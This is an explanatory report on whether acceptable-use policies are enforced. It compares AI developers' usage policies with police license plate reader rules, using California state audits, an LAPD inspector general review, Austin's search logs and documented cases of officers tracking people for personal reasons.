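# Are acceptable-use policies for AI systems enforced in practice?

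## What is an acceptable-use policy, and what counts as enforcing one?

An acceptable-use policy is a written statement of what people may and may not do with a tool. It binds the tool's users by contract, license, internal order or law. Websites, employers, schools and public libraries have long had such policies, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024); some libraries forbid patrons from making untraceable guns on the library's 3D printer. Each prohibition or condition in a policy is called a use restriction. Enforcement means preventing, detecting and responding to breaches of the policy. Verification is narrower and means checking, against evidence beyond the users' own word, that they followed the policy.

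### Who writes the rules

The company that develops an AI model usually writes its acceptable-use policy. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct use restrictions. Only seven of the policies explicitly restricted surveillance. A developer makes its policy binding by writing it into the terms of service that customers accept, or into the license under which others may use the model. Model cards and model behavior policies look similar but do not bind users. A model card is a fact sheet that comes with a model. It may list uses the developer considers out of scope, but ignoring it does not breach a contract. A model behavior policy covers what the model does, such as which requests it refuses, rather than how people use it.

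Governments have mostly focused on whether these policies exist. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies but, as Klyman pointed out, does not require them to enforce the policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, including by warning users or cutting them off.

Use policies for police technology have more authors, whose rules often apply in layers. One example is license plate readers, camera systems that read plates automatically and store each sighting in a searchable database. A state legislature may set the minimum requirements. California's Senate Bill 34, in force since 2016, requires public agencies with plate readers to adopt and publish a usage policy. According to the California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020), that policy must cover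 the authorized purposes, who may use the system, training, monitoring, sharing and how long the agency keeps the data. At least 28 states now have statutes on plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026).

A city can add its own ordinance, and the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) commits officers to following one. The police department then issues orders to its staff. The vendor, the company that supplies the tool and often holds its data and logs, turns some of the rules into settings. OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that after Washington State passed a license plate reader law in March 2026, the vendor Flock Safety announced that it had begun applying the law's 21-day limit on keeping data.

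The penalties available depend on who wrote the policy. A developer can close an account, and a police chief can discipline an officer. A legislature can create a right to sue, as Oregon's did in 2026 for residents when a company sells or misuses plate reader data (Nanguneri, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*, 2026). California's legislature, by contrast, has tried and failed five times to regulate Flock's cameras, according to LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

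### One clause from a developer, one from a police department

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who uses the company's Claude models. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026. Its section on surveillance and law enforcement forbids customers to use the models to "Target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". The clause covers monitoring of location, movements, communications or associations, whether live or through data collected earlier, and it names facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. A companion clause bars customers from using the models to make or suggest decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or charge. The policy allows tracking that people have agreed to, as in an app where the user has opted in, and legal research by police and courts. Anthropic revises the policy yearly. Its *2026 Usage Policy update*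 (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, informed partly by misuse in surveillance that the company had observed.

*Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025) is a general order from the Providence Police Department in Rhode Island to its officers. Its basic restriction is that an ALPR "shall only be used for official law enforcement business/criminal investigations." The order also prohibits personal use, harassment, and searches based solely on a characteristic such as race or religion. Officers don't need reasonable suspicion to use the system, but they may not use it for traffic violations or unpaid fines, or to assist federal immigration enforcement unless someone presents a judicial warrant.

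Both clauses depend on the user's purpose. A camera or a chatbot works the same way whatever the user intends, so anyone enforcing either clause has to find out why a person did something as well as what they did.

### How a license plate reader works

*EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026) dates the first American use of automated license plate readers (ALPRs) to 1998. It was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against their use for mass surveillance. Police began adopting the readers widely in the mid-2000s, according to the California State Auditor.

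License plate cameras are mounted on light poles and patrol cars. Software reads the plate number in each image and stores it with the date, time and location. It also checks the number against a list of wanted plates, called a hot list, and sends an alert when it finds a match. Agencies compile hot lists themselves or get them from state and federal bodies. The lists typically include stolen cars and vehicles linked to warrants or missing persons. Alerts can be wrong because a camera may misread a plate or the list may be out of date. In Providence, dispatchers therefore compare the photograph with the listed plate and confirm that police still want the vehicle. Even when an alert is correct, someone other than the wanted person may be driving.

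The system keeps each sighting whether or not the plate matches anything, which builds an archive of where ordinary drivers have been. Los Angeles police held 320 million images when the California auditors visited, and about 0.1 percent of them had matched a hot list at the time of capture. Officers can search such an archive for a full or partial plate, or for every vehicle that passed a given place at a given time.

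Police can often search other agencies' plate-reader archives as well as their own. A network search covers the data of many agencies at once. In the California auditors' statewide survey, roughly 84 percent of the agencies that operated plate readers shared their images. An agency with no cameras can also search the images that others collect. The person searching a city's data may therefore be someone that city's police never hired, trained or supervised.

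A hot-list alert that leads to a traffic stop is visible to the dispatcher and the driver, but when an officer looks up a former partner's car in the archive, the partner has no way of knowing. The main trace of an archive search is the log, which records who searched, when, for what, and the purpose or case number they typed in as the reason. The California auditors cited a 2016 Associated Press review that counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which officers resigned or were fired or suspended after misusing police databases of all kinds.

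### How a written rule takes effect

For a use restriction to have any effect, somebody has to decide who gets access, record each use, review the records, act on breaches and report the results.

The first step is to restrict who can access the data. Providence allows only trained officers and dispatchers, each with an individual login. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Rules Applicable to All Capture, Access, and Use of ALPRs Data* also require a unit commander to authorize each person. When a department skips this step, people with no need for the data can search it. If colleagues share a login, the log shows which account was used but not who used it.

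The contents of a good record are fairly settled. The San Jose Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Policy* (2016) requires each entry to show the date and time, the plate or other search terms, the searcher's name and department, and the purpose. Providence asks for a case or incident number "and/or a reason for the inquiry", so an officer can type a word or two without citing a case. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), an earlier version of the law it later passed, is more detailed and includes the system's responses as well as the queries in the "audit trail". Agencies there must now keep their logs for two years and obtain the vendor's logs, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Washington SB 6002*. The California auditors concluded that when users leave fields in these records blank or uninformative, an audit has almost no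 chance of identifying misuse.

Monitoring is a light review in which an administrator skims the log for red flags, such as an unknown user account. An audit, as the California State Auditor uses the word, is more thorough and requires the reviewer to assess where the risks are, select searches at random and check each one. An internal audit is conducted by the organization that uses the tool, and an independent audit by a body that neither runs nor uses it. In Providence, the professional standards office must check at least ten random searches every quarter and send the chief a memorandum. San José assigns its audits to a different unit from the one that administers the system, so that administrators do not audit their own work.

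If nobody reviews the log, a lack of reported violations can be mistaken for compliance. The California auditors searched four agencies' internal affairs files back to 2016 and found no case of license plate reader misuse. They did not treat this as proof that none had occurred, because the agencies had not been auditing searches and misuse could have gone unnoticed.

Someone then has to act on what the review finds. Officers in Providence who break the rules may face prosecution, civil liability, or administrative sanctions that comply with the union contract. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. Both documents use the word "may", so each organization can decide whether to act. If they never use these powers, users who break a rule learn that there is no penalty.

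Reporting shares the results with people outside the organization. Providence police must send the city council monthly reports for a year and quarterly reports after that. They must also give their audit reports to the Providence External Review Authority, an oversight body, and let it run its own checks in the system. A public web page lists the number of cameras, the outside organizations with access and the number of searches in the past 30 days. The San Francisco Police Department publishes its policies and usage statistics on a similar page. Such figures show how much a system is used, but not whether any search lacked a proper reason. If a department reports nothing, the council and the public have to rely on its assurance that it follows the policy.

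Software can carry out some restrictions without anyone reading a log. Flock deletes Providence's data after 30 days, and Anthropic runs safeguards that block certain outputs as the model produces them. This works best for things the software can measure, such as the age of a record. A program can refuse a search when the reason field is empty, but it is much harder for it to tell whether a stated reason is true.

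### Having a policy, following it and showing it

An agency can have a policy on paper even if the document is incomplete. In the California survey, 96 percent of the agencies with license plate readers reported having a policy, but none of the four agencies that the auditors examined closely had one that included everything the law required.

A police department can follow a policy without keeping any records, because compliance depends on what its officers do. If every officer in a small town searches only for stolen cars, they are obeying the rules even if their searches aren't logged. But without a log, their chief cannot prove it and would not notice the first officer who broke the rules.

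To show that people followed a policy, an organization needs evidence that someone other than the user can check. For a license plate search, that might be a log entry with a case number that matches a real file, for a crime that involved the car and that the officer was working on. A missing log or a skipped audit shows only that nobody verified the searches, which calls for a different remedy than abuse does.

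### Why the best evidence comes from the police

Police plate readers are the best-documented case mainly because their use can be recorded and reviewed, rather than because of how officers behave. The systems can log each search in a fixed format. Police departments are public bodies, so journalists and residents can request those logs under public records laws. California also requires periodic audits, and Washington has required at least one internal audit a year since March 2026. AI developers are private companies, and Klyman found that they rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

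Access to the police records is limited. Washington's law exempts plate reader data from the state's Public Records Act, according to MRSC, which advises local governments there. Agencies must also partly redact unique identifiers in their logs before releasing them.

A plate search is also much simpler to judge than a conversation with a general AI model. It is a single act with a handful of fields, and a reviewer has to decide whether the officer had a case that called for searching that plate. A conversation can cover many subjects, and the text may not reveal what the user intends. Suppose someone asks a model for code that maps a phone's location history. Anthropic's clause allows the request if the phone's owner has agreed and prohibits it if the user is secretly following a spouse, but the code could be identical in both cases, and the conversation wouldn't show which was true. Klyman,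 in a post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, warned that enforcement may require developers to watch users closely, which would reduce their privacy, or may lead models to refuse more harmless requests.

Police failures at the simpler task are therefore a reason to ask AI companies for evidence, though they do not show how well those companies perform. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over a police auditor, because it can examine the whole exchange, while the auditor often has only the few words an officer typed into a box. The developer loses that advantage when it releases a model for others to run on their own machines, as 12 of the 30 developers in Klyman's study had done with their main models.

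## What did auditors find at four California police agencies, and what had changed six years later?

California's license plate reader law, Senate Bill 34, had been in force for three years when the California State Auditor began examining whether police were following it. A legislative committee had ordered the audit and chosen the four agencies: the Fresno and Los Angeles police departments and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriff's offices. The auditors published their report in February 2020. An inspector general reviewed the Los Angeles department again in July 2026, so the department's later practice can be compared with its promises.

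### How the audit worked

The auditors first sent a questionnaire to 391 police and sheriff's departments across the state. Of the 381 that replied, 230 were using license plate readers, and 96 percent of those said they had a policy. The auditors did not verify the answers.

The auditors then examined the four agencies directly. They compared each written policy with the elements the law requires, read vendor contracts, and checked how each agency opened and closed user accounts. They also analyzed six months of search records from 2019 and reviewed internal affairs files for misuse. Their published list of methods does not include matching individual searches to case files, so the audit could establish whether an agency was able to detect misuse, but not how often misuse happened.

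The committee picked the four agencies, so they are not a random sample of California police, but they vary widely in size. At the Marin sheriff's office, 38 people could search plate reader data, compared with 13,000 at the Los Angeles Police Department.

### Gaps in policies, accounts and contracts

The Los Angeles Police Department had no license plate reader policy, although it had used the same camera supplier since 2007. The lieutenant who ran the program had assumed the department's general IT policies covered it. He changed his mind when the auditors showed him what those policies left out, and began drafting a new policy in October 2019.

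The other three agencies had incomplete policies, none of which fully stated who could use the system or how the agency would monitor users. Sacramento's policy didn't cover data sales. Its administrator explained that the office didn't sell data, but the auditors objected that a policy must also state what staff may not do.

The four agencies controlled user accounts loosely. None required a supervisor to approve a new account. In Los Angeles, the IT division put the search software on every computer it handed out, regardless of the recipient's job. Neither Los Angeles nor Fresno required training before people could search.

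Marin and Sacramento also took too long to close former employees' accounts. In Marin, an email of August 6, 2019 announced that an employee was leaving. The auditors found the account still open on October 22 and watched the administrator close it. In Sacramento, one former employee's name took 46 days to reach the list IT staff used to close accounts. Both offices used web-based software, so a former employee with an open account could have searched license plates from a home computer.

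The administrators in Marin and Los Angeles saw little need for supervisors to approve accounts. They reasoned that their staff could already see criminal records, which are more confidential than pictures of license plates. The auditors disagreed because criminal records concern people who have had dealings with the police, whereas the cameras record every driver who passes. Someone who combined months of sightings with other data could work out a driver's religion or politics. The auditors cited a 2012 newspaper report that New York police had collected the plate numbers of cars parked near a mosque.

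Contracts were the third weak point. Fresno, Marin and Sacramento stored their images on the servers of a vendor, Vigilant Solutions. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data recommends that such contracts specify who owns the data, where the vendor stores it, who can see it and how the vendor protects it. None of the three contracts covered all of this, and Marin's, which was nine years old, covered none of it. Vigilant said it met the FBI's standards, and the auditors had no reason to doubt that, but they pointed out that the agencies had no guarantee of this.

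The Los Angeles Police Department kept its images in a city data center and searched them with software from Palantir. When auditors asked for its agreement with Palantir, the department produced two expired contracts and a 2018 purchasing agreement. None contained the security terms that the FBI requires for vendors with access to criminal justice data.

### How long the agencies kept data, and how far back they searched

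State law let each agency choose its own retention period. None of the four had considered how useful older images were to its investigators. Fresno took its one-year period from a state law on video monitoring records. Sacramento cited a general law that bars some cities from destroying records less than two years old.

The auditors used the agencies' own search records to see how old the images were that investigators looked for.

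| | Fresno | Los Angeles | Marin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches analyzed | 850 | 28,874 | 26 | 4,262 |
| For images up to 6 months old | 92% | 42% | 88% | 84% |
| For images 6 months to 1 year old | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| For images 1 to 2 years old | 1% | 29% | 0% | 11% |
| For images over 2 years old | 1% | 21% | 4% | 1% |
| Agency's retention period | 1 year | 5 years | 2 years | 2 years |

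Some searches went back further than the agency's retention period, probably because staff were looking at images from agencies that kept them longer. The auditors also analyzed 46,000 searches in which the user gave no dates. For these, Vigilant's software displayed the 50 most recent records, and investigators at Fresno, Marin and Sacramento often viewed only those.

This is good evidence that Fresno and Sacramento rarely needed old images. Marin's percentages suggest the same, but they come from only 26 searches. In Los Angeles, however, half of the searches were for images more than a year old. Old images may also be useful even if people rarely search for them. The auditors acknowledged that prosecutors can bring a murder charge at any time, so a homicide detective might need an image of any age. They recommended that each agency base its retention period on its own needs and that the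 legislature set an upper limit. At the time, at least 13 other states had a limit, and eight of them set it at six months or less. Nearly 80 percent of the California agencies with plate readers kept images for longer than six months.

Marin and Sacramento were also keeping old hot lists. Vigilant's software automatically deleted images at the end of the retention period, but an expired hot list only stopped producing alerts and stayed on the vendor's servers until someone deleted it by hand. The administrators had assumed that the software deleted the lists too. Marin had kept an expired list of sex offenders for five years, and Sacramento had kept several lists for as long as six years, including one of people with warrants. Both agreed to delete them after the auditors pointed them out.

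### Why nobody had audited the searches

None of the four agencies had audited its users' searches, although state law already required periodic audits and the policies at Fresno and Sacramento also called for them.

Officials gave mundane explanations for not doing the required audits. Fresno's administrator thought the department's Audits and Inspections Division was responsible, but the sergeant who ran that division had not heard of the requirement until the state auditors arrived. Sacramento's policy assigned the audits to the plate reader administrator, but the officer who held that job until April 2019 said her predecessor had never told her to do them. Her successor said he didn't have the staff. Marin's administrator did not know that the law required audits.

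The auditors thought incomplete policies had probably contributed to the lack of audits. That may be true of Fresno, whose policy didn't specify who should do the audits or how often. But Sacramento also lacked audits, even though its policy named the person responsible for them.

Los Angeles police administrators could not look up users' searches themselves and had to ask an engineer at the software contractor to write and run a query. The department had recognized this as an obstacle in 2015. An upgrade then gave administrators an audit screen, but later upgrades made it unusable. The auditors agreed that a working tool would help, but they did not accept its absence as an excuse because the department could have requested the data at any time.

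Fresno and Marin started reviewing searches after the state audit began. Fresno drew a random sample but recorded its method only in handwritten notes. Marin's administrator looked for searches with no stated reason or an implausible one. At both agencies, the reviewer also used the system, which created a conflict of interest.

Even a careful reviewer would have struggled with the records. Sacramento didn't require users to enter a case number or a reason, and in 66 percent of searches they entered neither. The other three agencies required both, but the software accepted almost any text. In the case number field, some Los Angeles users typed "investigation" or a description of a car.

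In its formal reply to the audit, Marin pointed out that the auditors had found no evidence of misuse in its internal affairs files. The auditors replied that, without audits, misuse at Marin could have gone unnoticed.

Police forces that look for misuse often find some. The auditors cited the California Highway Patrol, which investigated 11 cases of database misuse in 2018. Three involved officers who had looked up license plates without needing the information. Those officers used a different database, so the figure can't be used to estimate misuse at the four agencies. But it does suggest that when an agency hasn't been checking for misuse, having no recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

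### What the agencies and the legislature did next

The auditors gave each agency until April 2020 to ensure that its search logs were complete enough to audit, until February 2021 to write an audit plan, and until June 2021 to finish its first audit. The State Auditor's office then published the agencies' progress reports word for word, with its own rating beside each one.

Los Angeles missed the first deadline. According to its replies in the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses*, the department was drafting a policy in April 2020 and aimed to present the completed version in June. In August it blamed a further delay on the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. It issued its first license plate reader policy in December 2020. The order, LAPD's *Automated License Plate Recognition Usage* (2020), required the department's Audit Division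 to conduct "periodic audits" in line with its annual plan. It also required the department to keep search records for at least five years and to keep audit reports open to the public indefinitely.

In October 2021 the department sent the State Auditor a passage from this policy in response to a recommendation that it assess whether the logs were complete and accurate. The office rated the recommendation "Fully Implemented," but the department's published reply quotes a rule that the logs must contain certain fields and doesn't describe anyone checking them. The policy also didn't specify how often audits should take place, which the auditors had asked every agency to do.

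Fresno told the auditors in August 2020 that it was already auditing its data every quarter. It sent no reply at the one-year mark. According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*, Fresno later reported that it had done an audit on June 1, 2021, and it too received the top rating. Its one-sentence statement doesn't include how many searches the department reviewed or what it found.

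Sacramento was slower to answer. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 48 Responses*, on expired hot lists, shows no reply from the sheriff's office at 60 days, six months or one year. In October 2021 the office reported that it now replaced its hot lists with fresh data at least once a day, and that plates users added by hand would expire within 30 days. The daily replacement addressed the cause of the problem, since nobody had to remember to delete old lists any more.

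The Sacramento County Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, published *Keep Your Eyes Off My Privacy!* (2024). The sheriff's office had given the jurors an internal audit of searches from 2022. Its administrator picked ten days between February and November and checked ten random searches from each. All 100 had both case information and a reason, an improvement on 2019, when two-thirds of searches had neither.

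The same internal audit also found that many case number entries were too vague to identify a case, and the software accepted random characters. The new practice had filled the empty fields, but it did not ensure that a reviewer could trace a search to an investigation. The grand jury called the office's audits "cursory" and said they followed no schedule. It recommended an internal audit every quarter and an outside audit every year, with the results posted online.

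The State Auditor had also asked the legislature to specify how often agencies must audit and to require that the audits cover users' searches. *Senate Bill No. 210* (2021), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required an annual audit of searches and made agencies delete sightings within 24 hours unless the plate was on a hot list. The deletion rule went much further than the auditors, who had asked for a maximum retention period but had not proposed a figure. Los Angeles would have had to delete nearly all of its five-year archive.

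The bill died in the Senate. A second bill, which would have had the state's Department of Justice write a model policy for local police, died in the Assembly. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses* lists the model policy as proposed but not enacted as of February 2022. The law still left agencies to decide what its requirement for "periodic" audits meant.

### Los Angeles in 2026

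The Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the city's police department, has its own inspector general. On July 10, 2026, the inspector general's office released its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*.

In 2019 the department had three fixed cameras and 393 mobile ones. By 2026 it could draw on 298 cameras on poles, 140 on the roofs of patrol cars and about 1,500 inside them. In August and September 2025 its cameras read plates 210 million times, equal to about two-thirds of all the images the department had stored when the state auditors visited.

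In the five and a half years since the department adopted its policy, the Audit Division had issued only one report on license plate readers, in 2022. This may not have breached the policy, which required audits but set no minimum number.

The 2022 audit found that inactive accounts were still open. In response, a system administrator now checks every weekday for people who have left and closes their accounts. Accounts also shut down automatically after 90 days without use. New users must take a two-hour course and pass a quiz before they can search, whereas in 2019 they needed no training. The department doesn't require refresher courses, although the state auditors recommended them.

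The department still keeps data for five years, but in the systems from two of its three vendors, Motorola Solutions and Axon, ordinary users can now search only the most recent two years. A manager can open older data on special request. In 2019, about a fifth of the department's searches were for images more than two years old.

Between formal audits, the department relies on its Information Technology Bureau, whose staff check the search records each month for particular terms. According to the Office of the Inspector General, staff don't formally document these checks, which are meant to ensure administrative compliance, not to detect misconduct. The commanding officer may see the results on request. The checks suggest that staff can now access the search data fairly easily, whereas in 2019 they needed a contractor's engineer to do it.

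In one such check, in July 2025, the bureau searched the records for "immigration" and "ICE," the federal immigration enforcement agency, and found no instances. The inspector general noted that the request had not covered other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. A keyword search also catches only people who type the word. An officer who wanted to help immigration agents, or to follow a former partner, could enter "investigation" instead, and the search would miss it.

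The search forms still allow inconsistent entries. Flock and Motorola users type case details into a free-text box, as they did in the older system. Both tools now also have a dropdown menu, where Flock users pick a type of offense and Motorola users pick a reason, which can be as broad as "crime analysis." The inspector general concluded that the inconsistent entries make it much harder to audit users and spot misuse.

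The department also doesn't regularly inspect searches by the 15 other California police agencies it shares its data with, and its agreements don't require those agencies to audit their own searches.

The inspector general's review tested hot-list alerts, not archive searches, so it offers no new evidence on whether officers had proper reasons for those searches. Staff took two months of alerts from the cameras inside patrol cars and removed the duplicates, which left 5,911 distinct plates. They tried to find out what officers had done about each one, and watched body camera video of the stops that led to arrests. Officers had recovered 337 stolen vehicles and made 74 arrests. In 161 other cases, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car turned out not to be stolen, sometimes because nobody had updated the hot list. The office warned that these figures were incomplete because officers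 often recorded the wrong outcome or none.

### Missing agreements with vendors

The department had changed all its suppliers but still had problems with its contracts. Axon makes the cameras inside the patrol cars, but its software can't search for a license plate, so the department searches Axon's data through Flock's application. The inspector general asked for the agreement that governs Flock's access to this data, and the department could not produce one. Without it, the inspector general's office could not determine what access Flock had.

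The agreements that did exist were inconsistent. A 2023 memorandum with Flock let the company use recordings and data for any purpose. A second memorandum, from January 2025, covered 50 cameras that Flock had lent the city after the Palisades wildfire. It gave the police department ownership of the data but let Flock anonymize it and use it to improve its products. It had no provision for a data breach caused by Flock, and the space for the city attorney's signature was blank. The memorandum ran for six months, yet the cameras were still on loan when the inspector general reported almost a year and a half later.

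Motorola's stronger contract prohibits the company from giving the department's data to ICE and lets the department audit the company's privacy and security program once a year. The differences between the three vendors show that the department could obtain enforceable terms when it negotiated a full contract, whereas with Flock it had often relied on donated or borrowed equipment and short memorandums.

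The inspector general recommended that the department stop deploying new cameras and signing new contracts until the public could comment. The office also recommended that the commission approve a formal agreement with every vendor, even when no payment is involved. It called for annual audits of searches and a clear warning to staff that misuse could lead to discipline. It noted that the State Auditor had already asked for better vendor contracts in 2020.

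The department's agreement with Flock expired on July 11, the day after the date on the review. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026) reported that the department had asked Flock to reconsider the terms on how it collects and uses data. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, told news outlets that the department wanted more protection for the information, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026).

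On July 14 the commission approved a suspension of Flock camera deployment pending more oversight and public input, as *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) recounts. The break was not necessarily permanent. Nine days later the department was negotiating a new contract with Flock, according to Barajas (2026), in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?*

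## Do search logs show why a search was made, and does anyone read them?

A search log rarely proves why an officer looked up a plate, because the stated reason is whatever the officer types or picks from a menu. Logs have still exposed many officers who were following former partners or checking on people they knew. In several of those cases, the searches had gone on for months or years before anyone read the log.

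### Four ways a log can fail

A public authority may have no search log to review, even if whoever runs the cameras has logged every search. Officials in Millcreek, Utah, found a Flock camera on city property in August 2026 and removed it because they could not determine who had installed it or who had access to it. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, could not identify the owner of several cameras there. Both cases appear in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit law firm, is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San José over their plate readers.

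Other logs record which account was used but not who used it. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who had allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Anyone who read the log would have suspected the colleague first. In Louisville, Kentucky, a detective faced discipline for sharing his login with an agent of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, against city policy, according to the Institute for Justice. Even when officers use their own logins, the log may not show who wanted the information. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten unauthorized searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

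The reason field in many logs is empty or meaningless. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons for 230,000 searches over two years. Three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," made up nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la," and nobody noticed. The title of Collins (2026), *I don't remember the case number leave me alone*, comes from another such entry. The institute also cites a Houston Chronicle analysis in which Houston police employees gave little or no justification for the overwhelming majority of their searches.

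Even a complete log can go unread. When city auditors in Austin, Texas, compared the city's police department with six others, Dallas and San Antonio said they did not audit their plate reader data. San Antonio's police had 740 cameras in their cars and kept the data for two years. In Haines City, Florida, an officer allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. At about one search a day, a simple count of repeated searches would have shown the pattern within weeks.

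An unread log is the easiest of these failures to fix, because someone can still read it. Nobody can recover a record that was never made, and an officer asked about a blank entry a year later may not remember the reason for the search.

A department can guard against several of these problems with one rule. The City of Bloomington, Indiana, says that its police must use individual logins, link each search to an active event number and give a valid reason, and that the department's logs are subject to regular audits.

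### Austin's missing reasons

Blank entries were common in Austin's records, even though the police department audits itself every quarter. The city council let the police resume using license plate readers in a trial that began in March 2024. The police had 40 fixed cameras and, by the following spring, nearly 500 in patrol cars. The council limited the readers' use to investigating crimes such as vehicle theft and human trafficking, and prohibited searches aimed at protest, reproductive care or immigration status.

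The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) covers March to December 2024. The auditors reviewed all 286 forms that officers had completed after making or attempting a stop based on an alert, and found no unjustified stops. They wrote only briefly about searches of the archive, noting that some had no case number, which the department's order required, and that others appeared to have no reason. They did not say how many.

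Staff in the police department's Risk Management Unit looked for such gaps only when they had time, and they had no set method. When they found one, they asked the officer or a supervisor to correct the entry. These corrections made the log more complete, but a reason added after a reviewer asks for it is weaker evidence than one entered before the search.

On June 2, 2025, two weeks after the auditors presented their report to the council, Assistant Chief Sheldon Askew emailed council aides figures on the share of searches that had neither a case number nor a clear reason from the council's list. The Austin Chronicle obtained the email.

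| Quarter | Searches with no case number or clear reason |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | more than 20% |
| July to September 2024 | 11% |
| October to December 2024 | 16% |
| January to March 2025 | more than 20% |

The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit community pushback* (2025) reports a similar figure from council member Mike Siegel, who said that 18 percent of Flock searches lacked the required reason. The department audited the program every quarter, and its policy called for yearly training that stressed documenting the reason, but neither produced a lasting improvement.

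The figures don't show how many of these searches were improper. The department declined to tell council offices or the city auditors why officers had made them, saying this could harm active investigations. In its reply to the audit, it said compliance was high and the gap was mainly in documentation. Askew also wrote that neither the council's resolution nor department policy required a case number, which contradicts the city auditors' reading of the order. Officers may have had good grounds for nearly all the searches, but the log didn't show this for about one in five.

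In late April 2025 the department made the reason field mandatory and gave officers a list of reasons that matched the council's resolution. It also asked Flock to make the case number mandatory, which Flock expected to do by October 1. Sergeants in the auto theft unit were to review police reports alongside the search history. The sergeants' review was the most likely of these measures to catch a false reason, since the others only required officers to enter something.

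The changes had little time to work. The city decided in June to halt the program (Community Impact, *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback*, 2025). Its contract with Flock ended on July 1 (The Austin Chronicle, *Austin rejects mass surveillance amid mass deportations*), about two months after the reason field became mandatory and three months before the case number requirement was due to start. KEDT reported in September 2026 that Austin police no longer had Flock cameras.

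Askew's figures end in March 2025, so they can't show whether the mandatory field helped. Later figures would also be hard to interpret, because once the software rejects blank entries, the share of blanks falls to zero no matter how officers use the system. The new entries may be as vague as Sacramento's were.

### Phone locations bought by federal agencies

Reviewers also need a rule to compare the logged searches with. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought and used phone-location data without first developing sufficient policies.

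Companies gather location records from people's phones, which the government calls commercial telemetry data, and sell access to them. An agency that buys access can see where a phone has been without going to the phone's network provider. The inspector general identified nine contracts for access to two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*.

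Federal law and the department's own policies required an agency to have an approved privacy impact assessment before it bought or used such data. The assessment sets out what personal information a system holds, what could go wrong and how the agency will limit the risks. The three agencies had not followed that requirement. The inspector general's audit also described an official who had used the data to track coworkers. Police plate reader logs show the same kind of misuse, but this tool could also follow people who were not driving.

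In two of eight recommendations, the inspector general asked Customs and Border Protection and ICE to stop using the data until their privacy assessments were complete and approved. ICE at first rejected this advice, and the department defended the data as important, but ICE later began to seek approval. Both recommendations are still listed as open.

Another recommendation called for a department-wide policy to ensure oversight of how staff use the data. It was still open on September 9, 2026, three years after the audit, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open*. The same review notes that an open recommendation doesn't prove the department lacks safeguards, and that official records give conflicting statuses for some of the other recommendations. Members of Congress have asked the inspector general for a second investigation.

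### Officers who searched for personal reasons

The Institute for Justice describes its database as the most comprehensive public list of plate reader abuse. The list grew from 197 incidents in early September 2026 to 279 in mid-October. Its introduction gives rounder numbers, "more than 100" in the earlier version and "more than 200" in the later one.

Each entry summarizes an incident and links to a source, often a news report. Many describe allegations that no court has tested. The cases below differ widely in how the searches came to light and in their outcomes.

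| Place | Conduct | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 searches for an ex-girlfriend's plates in ten days | An audit | The officer lost his job |
| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 alleged searches for a woman the deputy wanted to date | Reporters noticed unusual patterns in the department's audit data | Arrest |
| Berkeley, Illinois | Alleged misuse of Flock | A person discovered through the website HaveIBeenFlocked that someone had looked up their plate | The officer resigned during the investigation |
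| Oklahoma City, Oklahoma | Searches for personal reasons over several months | A complaint from a member of the public | Three-day suspension |
| Winnebago County, Illinois | Alleged monitoring of an ex-girlfriend and her new partner | The victims sought an order of protection | Charges of stalking and official misconduct |
| Jerome County, Idaho | Hundreds of searches for the sheriff's wife's vehicle | The sheriff's chief deputy reported it | The state attorney general found no crime; the sheriff retired two years early |
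| Apache Junction, Arizona | A search for the location of the officer's wife | The officer mentioned it to another police department | The officer resigned |

The Little Rock audit worked as intended. Internal audits also led to the firing and arrest of two deputies in Habersham County, Georgia, after which the sheriff's office restricted how deputies could use the cameras. But outsiders often noticed misuse first. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office acted only after a reporter inquired. It then determined that a deputy had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and fired him. The woman told investigators that she had known about the searches.

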